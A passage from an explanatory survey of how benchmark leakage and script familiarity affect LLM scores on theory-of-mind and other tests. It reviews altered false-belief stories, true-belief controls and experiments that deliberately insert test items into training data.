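In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new benchmark, which the curve converts into an expected 37% on the old, harder one. It actually scores 72% on the old benchmark, so δ is 35 points. Subtracting the new score from the old would give only 12 points and miss most of the effect. To judge whether chance could produce such a result, the researchers repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the models and items.

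What δ means depends on the new benchmark:

- Reworded copies of the old items detect a model that depends on the exact wording.
- New items of the same kind detect a model that does well on the published items and their paraphrases but not on others like them.
- A different benchmark for the same skill detects a model whose success is limited to one benchmark, though the two may differ in other ways. Phi-2 had a δ of 36 points on GSM8K compared with MathQA, probably because MathQA demanded an immediate multiple-choice answer while GSM8K left room for working.

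To check ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues trained models on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure the true inflation. With new items, ConStat detected contamination in 98% of the 61 models tested, and its estimates of the inflation closely followed the true values (r² = 0.94). Among the reference models, all from 2024 or earlier, new items revealed inflation of 3 to 8 points in four cases, including 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and 6.6 for Llama 3 70B on ARC, a science test. Rewording the published items revealed no inflation in any of the reference models.

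ConStat's result is relative to the reference models. If they have all gained equally from a leak, the curve includes the gain as part of normal performance and δ is zero. The method would therefore fail on Sally–Anne, since any recent model has learned the plot. SocialIQa is a better candidate because it has thousands of items and researchers have tested many models on it. The ConStat study covered GSM8K, ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, so it provides no estimate for a social test.

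### Newer studies

Much of the evidence on social tests is old. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still illustrates the worry about leakage with results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three other studies from 2026 start from new material but differ in how they try to ensure it is new and comparable.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test of Theory of Mind* (2026) introduces a custom game and tests whether its wording already appeared in public text. A search for twelve distinctive phrases in four public corpora, about 4.6 trillion tokens in total, found few or no occurrences, while common phrases appeared many times. Anyone writing new items could run the same check with little effort. It covers only the wording, and private training data could still contain games with the same structure.

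*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used GPT-5 to write 100 new stories for each condition, based on five examples. The researchers then compared embeddings of the old and new stories and found a clear separation in only one condition. The new stories therefore resemble the old ones in content, but they may be easier or harder. GPT-5 may also have reused the classic plots with new names.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses games against an adaptive opponent instead of stories. In one, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer decides whether to inspect. The other is rock-paper-scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, because models have habits tied to the usual names. The study compared several models with 251 people. GPT-5 earned about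 as much as people did in the first game and did better than them in the second. GPT-4.1 earned much less than people in the first game, but caught up when it was instructed to predict the opponent's choice before making its own.

A model can't play such a game well just by repeating memorized answers, because the best move depends on what the opponent has just learned. Its training data may still have included good strategies, since both games are standard in economics. The study doesn't compare old items with new ones, so GPT-5's success doesn't show whether its scores on the published stories are inflated. But that success weakens the claim that models of this generation can use only memorized answers to predict what someone else will do.

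## Changing items so that the familiar answer is wrong

Newly written stories that follow the standard plot can't reveal script familiarity. To detect it, researchers keep the plot but change one fact so that the usual answer is wrong. A model then fails if it recites that answer or follows the standard script, but should succeed if it works out what the character knows. In the simplest version, the true-belief control, the character watches the object move.

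A failure on a changed item is hard to attribute to leakage, because the change may also make the story odder or less clear. Even a model that has never seen the test could then get it wrong.

### The transparent bag of popcorn

The best-known altered stories were a reply to Kosinski's early results with GPT-3.5. They include versions of his story about Sam and a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Kosinski found that davinci-003, an early version of GPT-3.5, assigned a 99% probability to the correct next word, "chocolate", after "She believes that the bag is full of".

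In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the bag to transparent plastic and added that its contents are visible, so Sam can see the popcorn despite the label. The model still assigned a probability of 95% to "chocolate" and 0% to "popcorn".

Making the bag transparent did change the model's answer to a second, indirect question. The text says that Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and the model completes "She loves eating". It preferred "chocolate" by 82% to 14% with the original bag, but "popcorn" by 58% to 36% with the transparent one. Ullman had at first reported a failure on both questions. He later traced the failure on this one to a double space before one of the sentences, which was enough to put "chocolate" ahead again.

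He tried eight kinds of alteration, four to the popcorn story and four to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. The second question about the cat is where the character will look for it.

| Alteration | Probability of the usual, now wrong answer: what the character believes | The same: what Sam loves eating, or where the character will look |
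|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% | 74% |
| Mark has phoned John to say that he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
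| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself | 99% | 54% |

The last alteration is particularly informative because it doesn't depend on transparency, labels or phone calls. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should think it is there. A model that has learned only that people in such stories look in the old place will give the wrong answer, as this model did.

Ullman argues that a failure like this should count for more than many successes. If a machine gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and conclude that it can multiply. He is right that a high average can hide a systematic failure. But unlike a multiplication problem, a question about a story sometimes has more than one defensible answer.

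He also decided against publishing a program that would generate more alterations, because developers could train on its output, and he apologised in a footnote for probably spoiling his own examples. Those examples have been online since February 2023, so a current model that gets the transparent popcorn bag right may have learned the answer to the altered item in training, along with the answer to the original.

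### From a few examples to 183

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) expanded Ullman's examples into a larger test of 183 examples. They wrote up to four alterations of each of Kosinski's stories and added true-belief controls. They tested several OpenAI models, the newest of which was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which has long since been superseded.

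On the original stories about a moved object, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly, compared with 83.3% when somebody had told the character about the move. It got 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when the object lay on them instead of in them. The older davinci-002 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two alterations. On questions about the person who moved the object, davinci-002 scored 93.8% and GPT-4 scored 68.8%.

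The newer model was therefore better at the standard story and worse at several of its exceptions, as expected if it had learned the script more firmly. The samples were small; a score of 71.4%, for example, could be 10 right answers out of 14. But a model guessing between two places would get about half right, so one that gets every answer wrong is biased towards the usual answer.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for that pull. People rarely write down what is obvious, so they are more likely to mention a character's belief when it is mistaken. Developers also train models to be helpful, and a helpful reader assumes that every detail is there for a reason, including a label that the character can't read. Either could produce these errors in a model that had never seen a false-belief test.

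The true-belief controls gave mixed results. Nearly all the models did well when a bottle of beer was correctly labelled "beer". But in one example from the paper, Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal moves it to box B while both are in the room. ChatGPT replied that Natalie would look in box A because she had not witnessed the move. This reason contradicts the story but fits the standard false-belief plot. ChatGPT gave the same answer, correctly, when Natalie had left the room before the move.

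An overall score can hide such a pattern. GPT-3.5 scored 70% on a sample of ToMi questions, but only 46% on the false-belief questions. A program that ignored the stories and always gave the most common answer would score 56% on the same sample. Much of the model's score therefore came from questions that don't require tracking a mistaken belief.

Shapira and colleagues also noticed that the best models tended to score higher on older tests. This could be a sign of leakage, since older tests have had more time to enter the training data, but researchers also make new tests harder because models have solved the old ones. In one case, a possible leak didn't help. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4 trained on some test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of benchmarks. One of the social tests in the study, on verbs such as "know" and "suspect", comes from that collection. GPT-4 scored 43% on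 it, while always choosing the most common answer would score 63%.

### People fail some of the altered stories too

Ullman's argument assumes that the alterations are trivial for people. Strachan and colleagues checked this in a control study with 757 people, who each read one altered story. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did badly, as in the earlier work, but the participants also failed on half of the alterations.

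The main objection to altered-item tests is that people may fail them too. If most people also say that Sam believes the transparent bag contains chocolate, then a model's identical answer can't show that it lacks an ability people have. Strachan and colleagues point out that many of the alterations change physical properties of the scene. People and models might fail because they follow the familiar script or because they don't consider that Sam can see into the bag, and the control study can't distinguish between these explanations.

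Despite this objection, a model's failure is still informative on versions that people pass, but researchers have to find out which versions people pass. Shapira and colleagues had a second author check each item but did not report human scores. GPT-4's two scores of 0% are therefore weaker evidence against the model than they seem, since both come from versions with objects that the character could see only by looking in the right direction.

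Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) discuss a more general form of the problem in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. An altered item can make extra demands that have little to do with understanding other minds, and these can hide the ability the test is meant to measure. Ullman himself had earlier called his own alterations trivial.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which demand causes the failure. They used 14 stories, each about a transparent container with a wrong label. In one, Anna is delighted to find a container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model must say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers added one small piece of information at a time and collected 20 answers to each version of each story.

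| What the story says | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent, and she reads the label | 20.4% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20.0% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 20.4% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40.4% |
| She reads, looks, and recognises what the label says | 27.1% |
| She reads, looks, and visualises what is inside | 55.7% |
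| She reads, looks, and recognises what is inside | 89.6% |

GPT-4 scored 20% on the basic version, where guessing would give 50%, so it usually chose the answer that matched the label. Describing the transparency more explicitly made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognised the contents raised accuracy to almost 90%. To control for the added words, another version said that she recognised what the label says, which helped very little. GPT-3.5 scored only 54.3% when the text said that Anna recognised the contents, just above guessing.

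Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. The result is good evidence against pure recitation, because a model repeating a stored answer would have kept choosing the label. It is weaker evidence of social understanding, because somebody who recognises ice cream knows that it is ice cream, so the added sentence supplies most of what the model was supposed to infer. The researchers similarly argue that a reasoner with a robust theory of mind would not need the hint.

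### New alterations for reasoning models

Any model trained after 2023 may have had Ullman's examples in its training data. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote a new story for each of his eight types. In one, a see-through shoe box labelled "nike shoes" contains children's toys. In another, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase while Adu is away. The researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini, and Claude with its reasoning on and off. The developers of these models have all since released newer ones.

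An answer scored 1 if both it and the reasoning were correct, and 0.5 if the reasoning was close to correct or the model corrected itself when asked to explain. The table averages the scores for the two questions about each story. The paper gives no scores for the eighth type, which asks about the person who moved the object.

| Alteration | Claude with reasoning | Claude without reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok 3 Mini |
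|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box with a wrong label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Character cannot read | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A friend has told him what is inside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| He wrote the wrong label himself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Object moved between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Object moved from on top of one thing to on top of another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
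| He has heard about the move | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Claude with reasoning got full marks on five types and zero on the other two. Without reasoning, it was less reliable. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and writes the wrong label himself. Claude replied that the label would override his memory of what he had put in the box. When the researchers asked why, it corrected its answer. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning helps a model find an answer it could already reach, and doesn't give it a new ability. The example fits that view, though asking "why?" may also have hinted that the first answer was wrong.

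There are at least two possible explanations for the two types that nearly every model failed. One is that the models had overlearned the script. In its reasoning about the flower, Claude identified the story as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest because he didn't know the flower had been moved. It didn't consider that a flower lying on a suitcase is in plain view.

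De Haan and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people easily picture the room and notice at once that Adu would see the flower, while a model has to work this out from words. The reasoning models' mostly correct answers to the see-through shoe box story lend this some support. That story states outright that you can see what is inside, whereas the flower stories leave the reader to infer what is visible. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that recognises a familiar plot may stop looking for further steps.

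A simpler possibility is that the items are unclear. In Ullman's version of the second story, John looks around the room when he returns. The new version leaves this out but keeps the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. Adu might well walk straight to the chest, so "the chest" is a defensible answer to where he will look. Another new item has a similar flaw. Jake, who can't read, comes to a road sign, and the question is which way he will turn. The story gives no way to tell, and this is the question on which GPT-5 scored zero.

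Each type is also tested with only one story, and the researchers didn't give the stories to people. The zeros therefore show that the models answer these stories the same way, but they are weak evidence that the answers are mistakes. Adding a sentence in which Adu looks around and sees the suitcase would be an easy way to find out more.

### True-belief controls and the word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues avoided transparent boxes and unreadable labels. In one scenario, Ed leaves his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study. Ed sees her do this in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. The text then ends with either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The order in which the story mentions the two places also varies, so a model can't succeed by always naming the first or last one. Half of the battery's 192 items are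 true-belief controls.

To see what the controls add, let F be a model's accuracy on the false-belief items and T its accuracy on the true-belief items. Since there are only two places to choose from, the model names the old place in a share F of the false-belief stories and in a share 1 − T of the true-belief stories. The difference between these shares measures how much the character's knowledge affects the answer:

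sensitivity = F − (1 − T) = F + T − 1

A model that always names the old place has F = 100% and T = 0%, so its sensitivity is zero. A perfect model has a sensitivity of 100 points. The next table shows the sensitivity of the base versions of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining.

| Model size (parameters) | Wording of the ending | False belief (F) | True belief (T) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
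| 1 billion | "thinks" | 29.2% | 75.0% | 4 points |
| 1 billion | "goes to get" | 25.0% | 77.1% | 2 points |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56.2% | 68.8% | 25 points |
| 7 billion | "goes to get" | 4.2% | 100% | 4 points |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 93.8% | 18.8% | 13 points |
| 13 billion | "goes to get" | 54.2% | 89.6% | 44 points |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 97.9% | 35.4% | 33 points |
| 32 billion | "goes to get" | 83.3% | 75.0% | 58 points |

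The largest model names the old place in 97.9% of the false-belief stories, but with the same wording it also does so in 64.6% of the stories in which the character watched the move. Reporting only the first figure would wrongly suggest near-perfect theory of mind. The story does affect the model's answers somewhat, since it names the old place a third less often when the character saw the move. With "goes to get", it distinguishes the two situations much more clearly, even though its false-belief score is lower.

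Leaked items are a poor explanation for this pattern. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no copy of the battery in the OLMo data they searched, though the search had gaps. The pattern itself is stronger evidence, because a leaked copy would also contain the true-belief versions, and a model that had memorised the answers would get those right. Instead, the errors tend to match the classic plot, in which the character misses the move, and this tendency is much stronger when the text contains "thinks".

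The verb "thinks" probably has this effect because of how people use it. If you say Ed thinks the shop is open, you suggest that it may be closed, since otherwise you would say he knows it is open. A model trained on many such sentences could learn that "thinks" often introduces a mistake. That would help it on every false-belief item and hurt it on every control, even if it had never seen a psychology test.

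Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this directly in the 7-billion-parameter instruct model. They recorded its internal activations on paired items that differed only in the ending, and computed the average difference between the activations for "thinks" and "goes to get". They added this difference to the activations while the model read a scenario left out of the calculation. For stories that ended with "goes to get", this raised accuracy on false belief and lowered it on true belief, as the word "thinks" itself does. Subtracting the difference when stories ended with "thinks" improved the true-belief answers. Adding it when false-belief stories already contained "thinks" reduced accuracy, possibly because it disrupted a model that was already near its maximum.

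Across all 17 open models in the study, larger ones did better on false belief and worse on true belief. Training to follow instructions weakened the effect of the verb, while training to reason strengthened it. The reasoning result should be read with some caution, because the researchers measured only the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out their steps as they normally do.

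#### The same stories with 41 models and 613 people

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models from five families on the same 192 items. What the character knew had a statistically significant effect on the answers of 14 models. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. That is higher than the 64% the figures above imply for this size, perhaps because the two teams computed the probability of a word differently and tested different stages of training.

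In an earlier experiment, 613 people each read one item, and 82.7% of their answers were correct. If the two kinds of item were equally common, their sensitivity was 2 × 82.7 − 100, or about 65 points, compared with 49 for the best models. People find these stories surprisingly hard, so a model should not need a perfect score to count as matching them.

People were also more likely to name the old place after "thinks" than after "looks for" or a similar phrase, so the bias is not unique to models. The size of this effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. The larger difference was in the effect of the character's knowledge, which Trott and colleagues found to be stronger in people than in any of the models. None of the models was among the strongest of its time, so this gap is weak evidence about the leading commercial systems.

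#### High effort, same average

Results for models that could reason before answering show that the problem isn't limited to next-word probabilities. De Haan and colleagues reprint another team's 2025 scores on a version of ToMi whose stories had been paraphrased to remove patterns that let a model guess the answer. The models include several versions of o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI's early reasoning models.

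| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini went from mediocre on both kinds of question to almost perfect on false belief and very poor on true belief. Its average stayed exactly the same, so reporting only the average would miss both changes, while reporting only the false-belief scores would show a large improvement. More reasoning instead improved o1's scores on the controls, so it does not always strengthen the usual answer.

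These models are now old, and de Haan and colleagues give no human scores for the paraphrased stories. The controls could be harder than they look, as the controls in the battery with Ed and his keys are for adults. Still, a model that consistently tracked what each character knows would be unlikely to score 100% on one version and 36% on the other.

### What could cause a failure

Altered items penalize a tendency towards the usual answer, so a model can score below chance on them even if no test item leaked. The drop from a standard story to an altered one therefore doesn't estimate how much leakage inflated the standard score. GPT-4 fell from 97.5% to 0% on Shapira and colleagues' transparent-container stories, but this doesn't mean that exposure added 97.5 points to its score.

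The drop does show that something other than the character's knowledge is influencing the answer. The possible causes below can occur together, and telling them apart requires further versions of the same story.

| Possible cause | Result that would point to it | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked item, whose stored answer the model repeats | The model passes the published story but does worse on standard stories with new details. It fails an altered version that keeps the published wording and recovers when the wording is new. | None of these studies isolates this cause, and the OLMo 2 models fail without any known leak of the items. |
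| Script familiarity | The model passes standard stories whatever the names and objects, and fails altered ones however they are worded. It succeeds when an unfamiliar plot requires the same inference. | Claude treated the story of the flower on the suitcase as a classic false-belief task. |
| A surface cue | The answer changes with a word or a piece of formatting that leaves the character's knowledge the same. | "Thinks" and "goes to get" led OLMo 2 to different answers, and a double space changed GPT-3.5's. |
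| A harder or ambiguous item | People fail it too, or the model gets a plain question wrong, such as whether Sam can see the popcorn. Accuracy recovers when the story states the missing step. | People failed half of the alterations, and GPT-4 rose from 20% to 90% when the story said that Anna recognised the contents. |

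## Estimating how many points leakage adds

A model may do better on leaked items because it saw them in training or because they are easier. Short, clear stories are the ones that textbooks and blog posts like to reprint, and they would probably be easier even for a model that had never seen them. Let L be a model's accuracy on the leaked items, C its accuracy on the clean items, and L₀ the accuracy it would have had on the leaked items without the leak. Then:

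L − C = (L − L₀) + (L₀ − C)

The first bracketed term is the effect of the leak, and the second is the difference in difficulty. Nobody can observe L₀ in a finished model. For the largest Llama 3 model, the implied gap on SocialIQa was about 4 points. If the flagged questions are 2 points easier than the others, difficulty accounts for half of the gap.

Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment. They can choose at random which test items go into the training data, so that the inserted and held-out items are about equally hard. Or they can train two otherwise identical models, one with the test and one without, and use the second model's score as L₀.

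### Seven benchmarks, inserted on purpose

Bordt and colleagues used random assignment. They pooled about 44,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (22%), PIQA (20%), HellaSwag (20%), WinoGrande (18%), SocialIQa (8%), BoolQ (6%) and ARC-Easy (6%). They held back 10,000 questions and scattered 4, 12, 32 or 144 copies of each of the others, with its correct answer, through the training text. They then trained models from scratch and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right option the highest probability.

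The models in the table each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that this ratio makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.

| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
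| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the two largest. With 144 copies, every model got nearly everything right, so the weakest model, which had the most room to improve, gained the most. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add up to 3 points under these conditions. In preliminary trials, one copy made a difference of one or two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

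The paper gives no separate result for SocialIQa. The smallest groups of inserted questions have 2,000 items, of which about 165 come from SocialIQa, so a separate score would have a standard error of almost 4 points. The average may also understate the effect for SocialIQa. The researchers removed most of its questions as near-duplicates so that a held-out question would not have a close copy in the training data, but in a real leak a model would see those copies too.

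The filtering made the comparison clean. A model that scored over 97% on the inserted questions scored 42.2% on held-out ones, while a model trained without the inserted questions scored 41.9%. Memorising thousands of questions did not measurably improve the first model's score on the rest. In *Soft Contamination*, by contrast, training on half of the murder mysteries improved scores on the other half just as much. But that experiment fine-tuned a capable model on worked solutions to one kind of puzzle, whereas these small models saw seven kinds of short questions scattered through ordinary web text.

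### Model size against data size

The effect of a leak grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the amount of other training data. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of the leaked questions added 5 points for the 124-million-parameter model and 20 points for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, twelve copies added 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, but had no detectable effect at 15 times that amount.

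In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found the same dilution in larger models. They trained pairs of models with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For one model in each pair, the training data also included inserted texts, some of them test items repeated up to 256 times. The inserted material made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. When a text had the same number of copies in both, models trained on the smaller corpus memorized it more strongly.

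These results cast some doubt on the estimate for Llama 3. All three of its sizes trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 94 times the Chinchilla amount for the 8-billion-parameter model but only about twice the amount for the 405-billion-parameter model. If the pattern from the small models holds at this scale, leaked SocialIQa questions should have helped the largest model far more than the smallest. Meta estimates gains of 2.6 points for the largest and 2.0 for the smallest. Such similar gains add to the suspicion that the flagged questions are simply easier, although this argument extrapolates to a model over 50 times larger than any in the experiments.

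### How leaked items fade

Bordt and colleagues tested whether a model forgets leaked questions by training their smallest model on 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text and inserting the questions only between one and two times that amount. After one further multiple of clean text, the leak still raised the score at every number of copies tested. After five further multiples, it no longer raised the score, even with 144 copies.

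The advantage on the leaked questions disappeared only when the later training text was new. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the advantage shrank at first but then stayed above zero.

They also added four copies of HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PIQA, but not SocialIQa, to the training data of OLMo-7B, an earlier Allen Institute model with about 7 billion parameters, and continued training it. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that increase had disappeared. Scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy were back to normal, while HellaSwag and PIQA each kept about 2 points of the increase.

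Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the model's weights slightly at every training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, each step multiplies what remains of an earlier update by 1 − γλ. With a constant learning rate, the share left after T steps is:

(1 − γλ)^T ≈ exp(−γλT)

For example, with γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. The models forgot leaked questions faster than this formula predicts, and did so even without weight decay, so Bordt and colleagues treat the formula as a rough upper limit on how much survives. By that measure, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

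They conclude that single test questions quite likely don't matter in the data-heavy training of many recent models. This seems too reassuring for a popular test, because its copies turn up throughout the crawl, not only at the start. The same paper found that questions spread evenly through training had the strongest effect, stronger even than those concentrated near the end. Developers also tend to add question-and-answer collections late, as in Olmo 3's midtraining, when little text follows to dilute them.

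In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found the same order of effects in machine translation. They inserted test sentences 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or evenly between 30% and 90%. Early exposure produced the highest peak but the smallest lasting gain, while evenly spaced exposure produced the largest lasting gain. In one case, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 copies of a German–English test early on. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, rose to about 70 and was still about 40 after roughly 100,000 more steps.

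That is compatible with what Bordt and colleagues found about complete forgetting, because the translation model trained on only about 1.4 times the Chinchilla amount of data after the early exposure. At a similar point, Bordt and colleagues' model had not forgotten its leaked questions either.

### Questions with and without answers

The translation experiments also separate leaked questions from leaked answers. Kocyigit and colleagues first removed the roughly 10% of test examples that were already in their training data. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, adding the source sentences alone, the reference translations alone, or both in the test's format. They added 1, 10 or 100 copies of each version.

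Including both source and translation in the training data raised the larger model's score by up to 30 BLEU points and the smaller model's by up to about 9. Including only one of them had small, inconsistent effects that did not grow with more copies. The complete pairs might have raised scores by improving the models' translation in general, so the researchers also tested the models on the following year's test, which was not in the training data. Scores rose by up to 26 points more on the leaked test than on the later one.

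When the researchers inserted the questions and answers as separate texts, the score rose more than with translations alone, though less than with complete pairs. Leakage can therefore raise a model's score even when a test's questions and answer key are on different pages.

In three languages that the training data otherwise lacked, even 100 copies added less than one point. The model seems to need some ability in a language before it can use leaked translations from it. Each condition had only one training run, and a BLEU point does not mean the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The exact sizes of the gains are therefore less reliable than the contrast between full and partial leaks.

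This suggests that, for a social test, a page with only the Maxi story is much less of a problem than one that also includes the answer, "he will look in the blue cupboard". The analogy is imperfect because a translation contains most of the information in its source, while the answer "drained" contains almost no information about Jesse's drive to the airport. The analogy also doesn't cover instruct training, where learning the answers alone can raise a score, as in the *LogProber* experiments.

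### Choosing an answer and writing one

In a multiple-choice test, a leak only has to make the right option slightly more probable than the others, but to reproduce a memorised written solution, a model has to get many tokens right in a row. If it gives each next token of the solution a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce 3 tokens 97% of the time, 100 tokens 37% of the time and 400 tokens only 2% of the time.

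Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by adding copies of written solutions to the MATH problems to the training data. They trained a separate model for each number of copies, which isolates the effect better than mixing different numbers of copies in one model but takes more compute, so they used only small models. Up to about 10 copies, scores stayed near those of models trained without the solutions. At around 100 copies, scores were nearly perfect. Those 100 copies make up 2% of the largest model's training tokens and about 20% of the smallest's, far more than a web crawl would contain by accident.

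Longer solutions were harder to recite, particularly at higher sampling temperatures. With 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those of 400 tokens. At temperature 0, length had little effect on heavily exposed models' accuracy, because their next-token predictions became more certain further into a solution.

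Leakage therefore raises both multiple-choice and written scores, but the amount of exposure to leaked items needed to raise them differs a lot. SocialIQa and most false-belief tests are among the more vulnerable, since their answers are one or a few words. The free answers in the faux pas and strange-stories tests are probably intermediate in vulnerability, because a grader accepts any wording and the model needs to remember only the gist.

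### Whether the gain survives rewording

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested two altered versions of the problems, one reworded with the same numbers and one with new numbers in the same wording. Models trained on up to 316 copies solved at most 0.04% of either version, so their near-perfect scores on the original problems came entirely from the exact text.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) found the opposite. Each of his 2,048 tasks shows a made-up key and four possible values to insert into a short database query or Python program. A private list determines which value belongs to the key. Nothing in the task reveals the correct value, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess.

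Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights) for each model and type of task, one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. The effect for each task is the model's accuracy with the adapter trained on that task's answer minus its accuracy with the other adapter, so the comparison holds difficulty constant.

| Model and type of task | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain in points | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming the data fields |
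|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Exposure to the answers clearly caused these gains, but their size is hard to apply to any real benchmark. Each adapter was trained on every answer 64 times, in two formats, and could in principle have gained 75 points. The gains would also have differed under other settings, which here included scale factors between 0.28 and 0.44 that presumably weaken the adapters and, for one model, a temperature of 1.8. The exposure came after pretraining, when a leak should have the strongest effect.

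The rewording was also mild in that the key and the correct value stayed the same, much like retelling the Sally–Anne story in new sentences but keeping Sally, the marble and the basket. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were much smaller and had to reproduce an entire solution after the wording of the problem changed. Bordt and colleagues cite an experiment closer to a real leak, in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points from training on rephrased benchmark questions. For current models, it is safer to assume that a reworded leak can raise the score.

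### Practice on the kind of task

A model can also gain points without seeing any test item, by training on similar questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish this from leakage and don't regard it as cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where athletes who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban such training. They propose giving every model the same training on the task before testing it.

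They compared 56 base models, divided into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to report adding instructions and question-like text to pretraining. The comparison used this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the point on the log scale of C at which a model starts to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

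The researchers then trained every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose remaining lead was small and not statistically significant.

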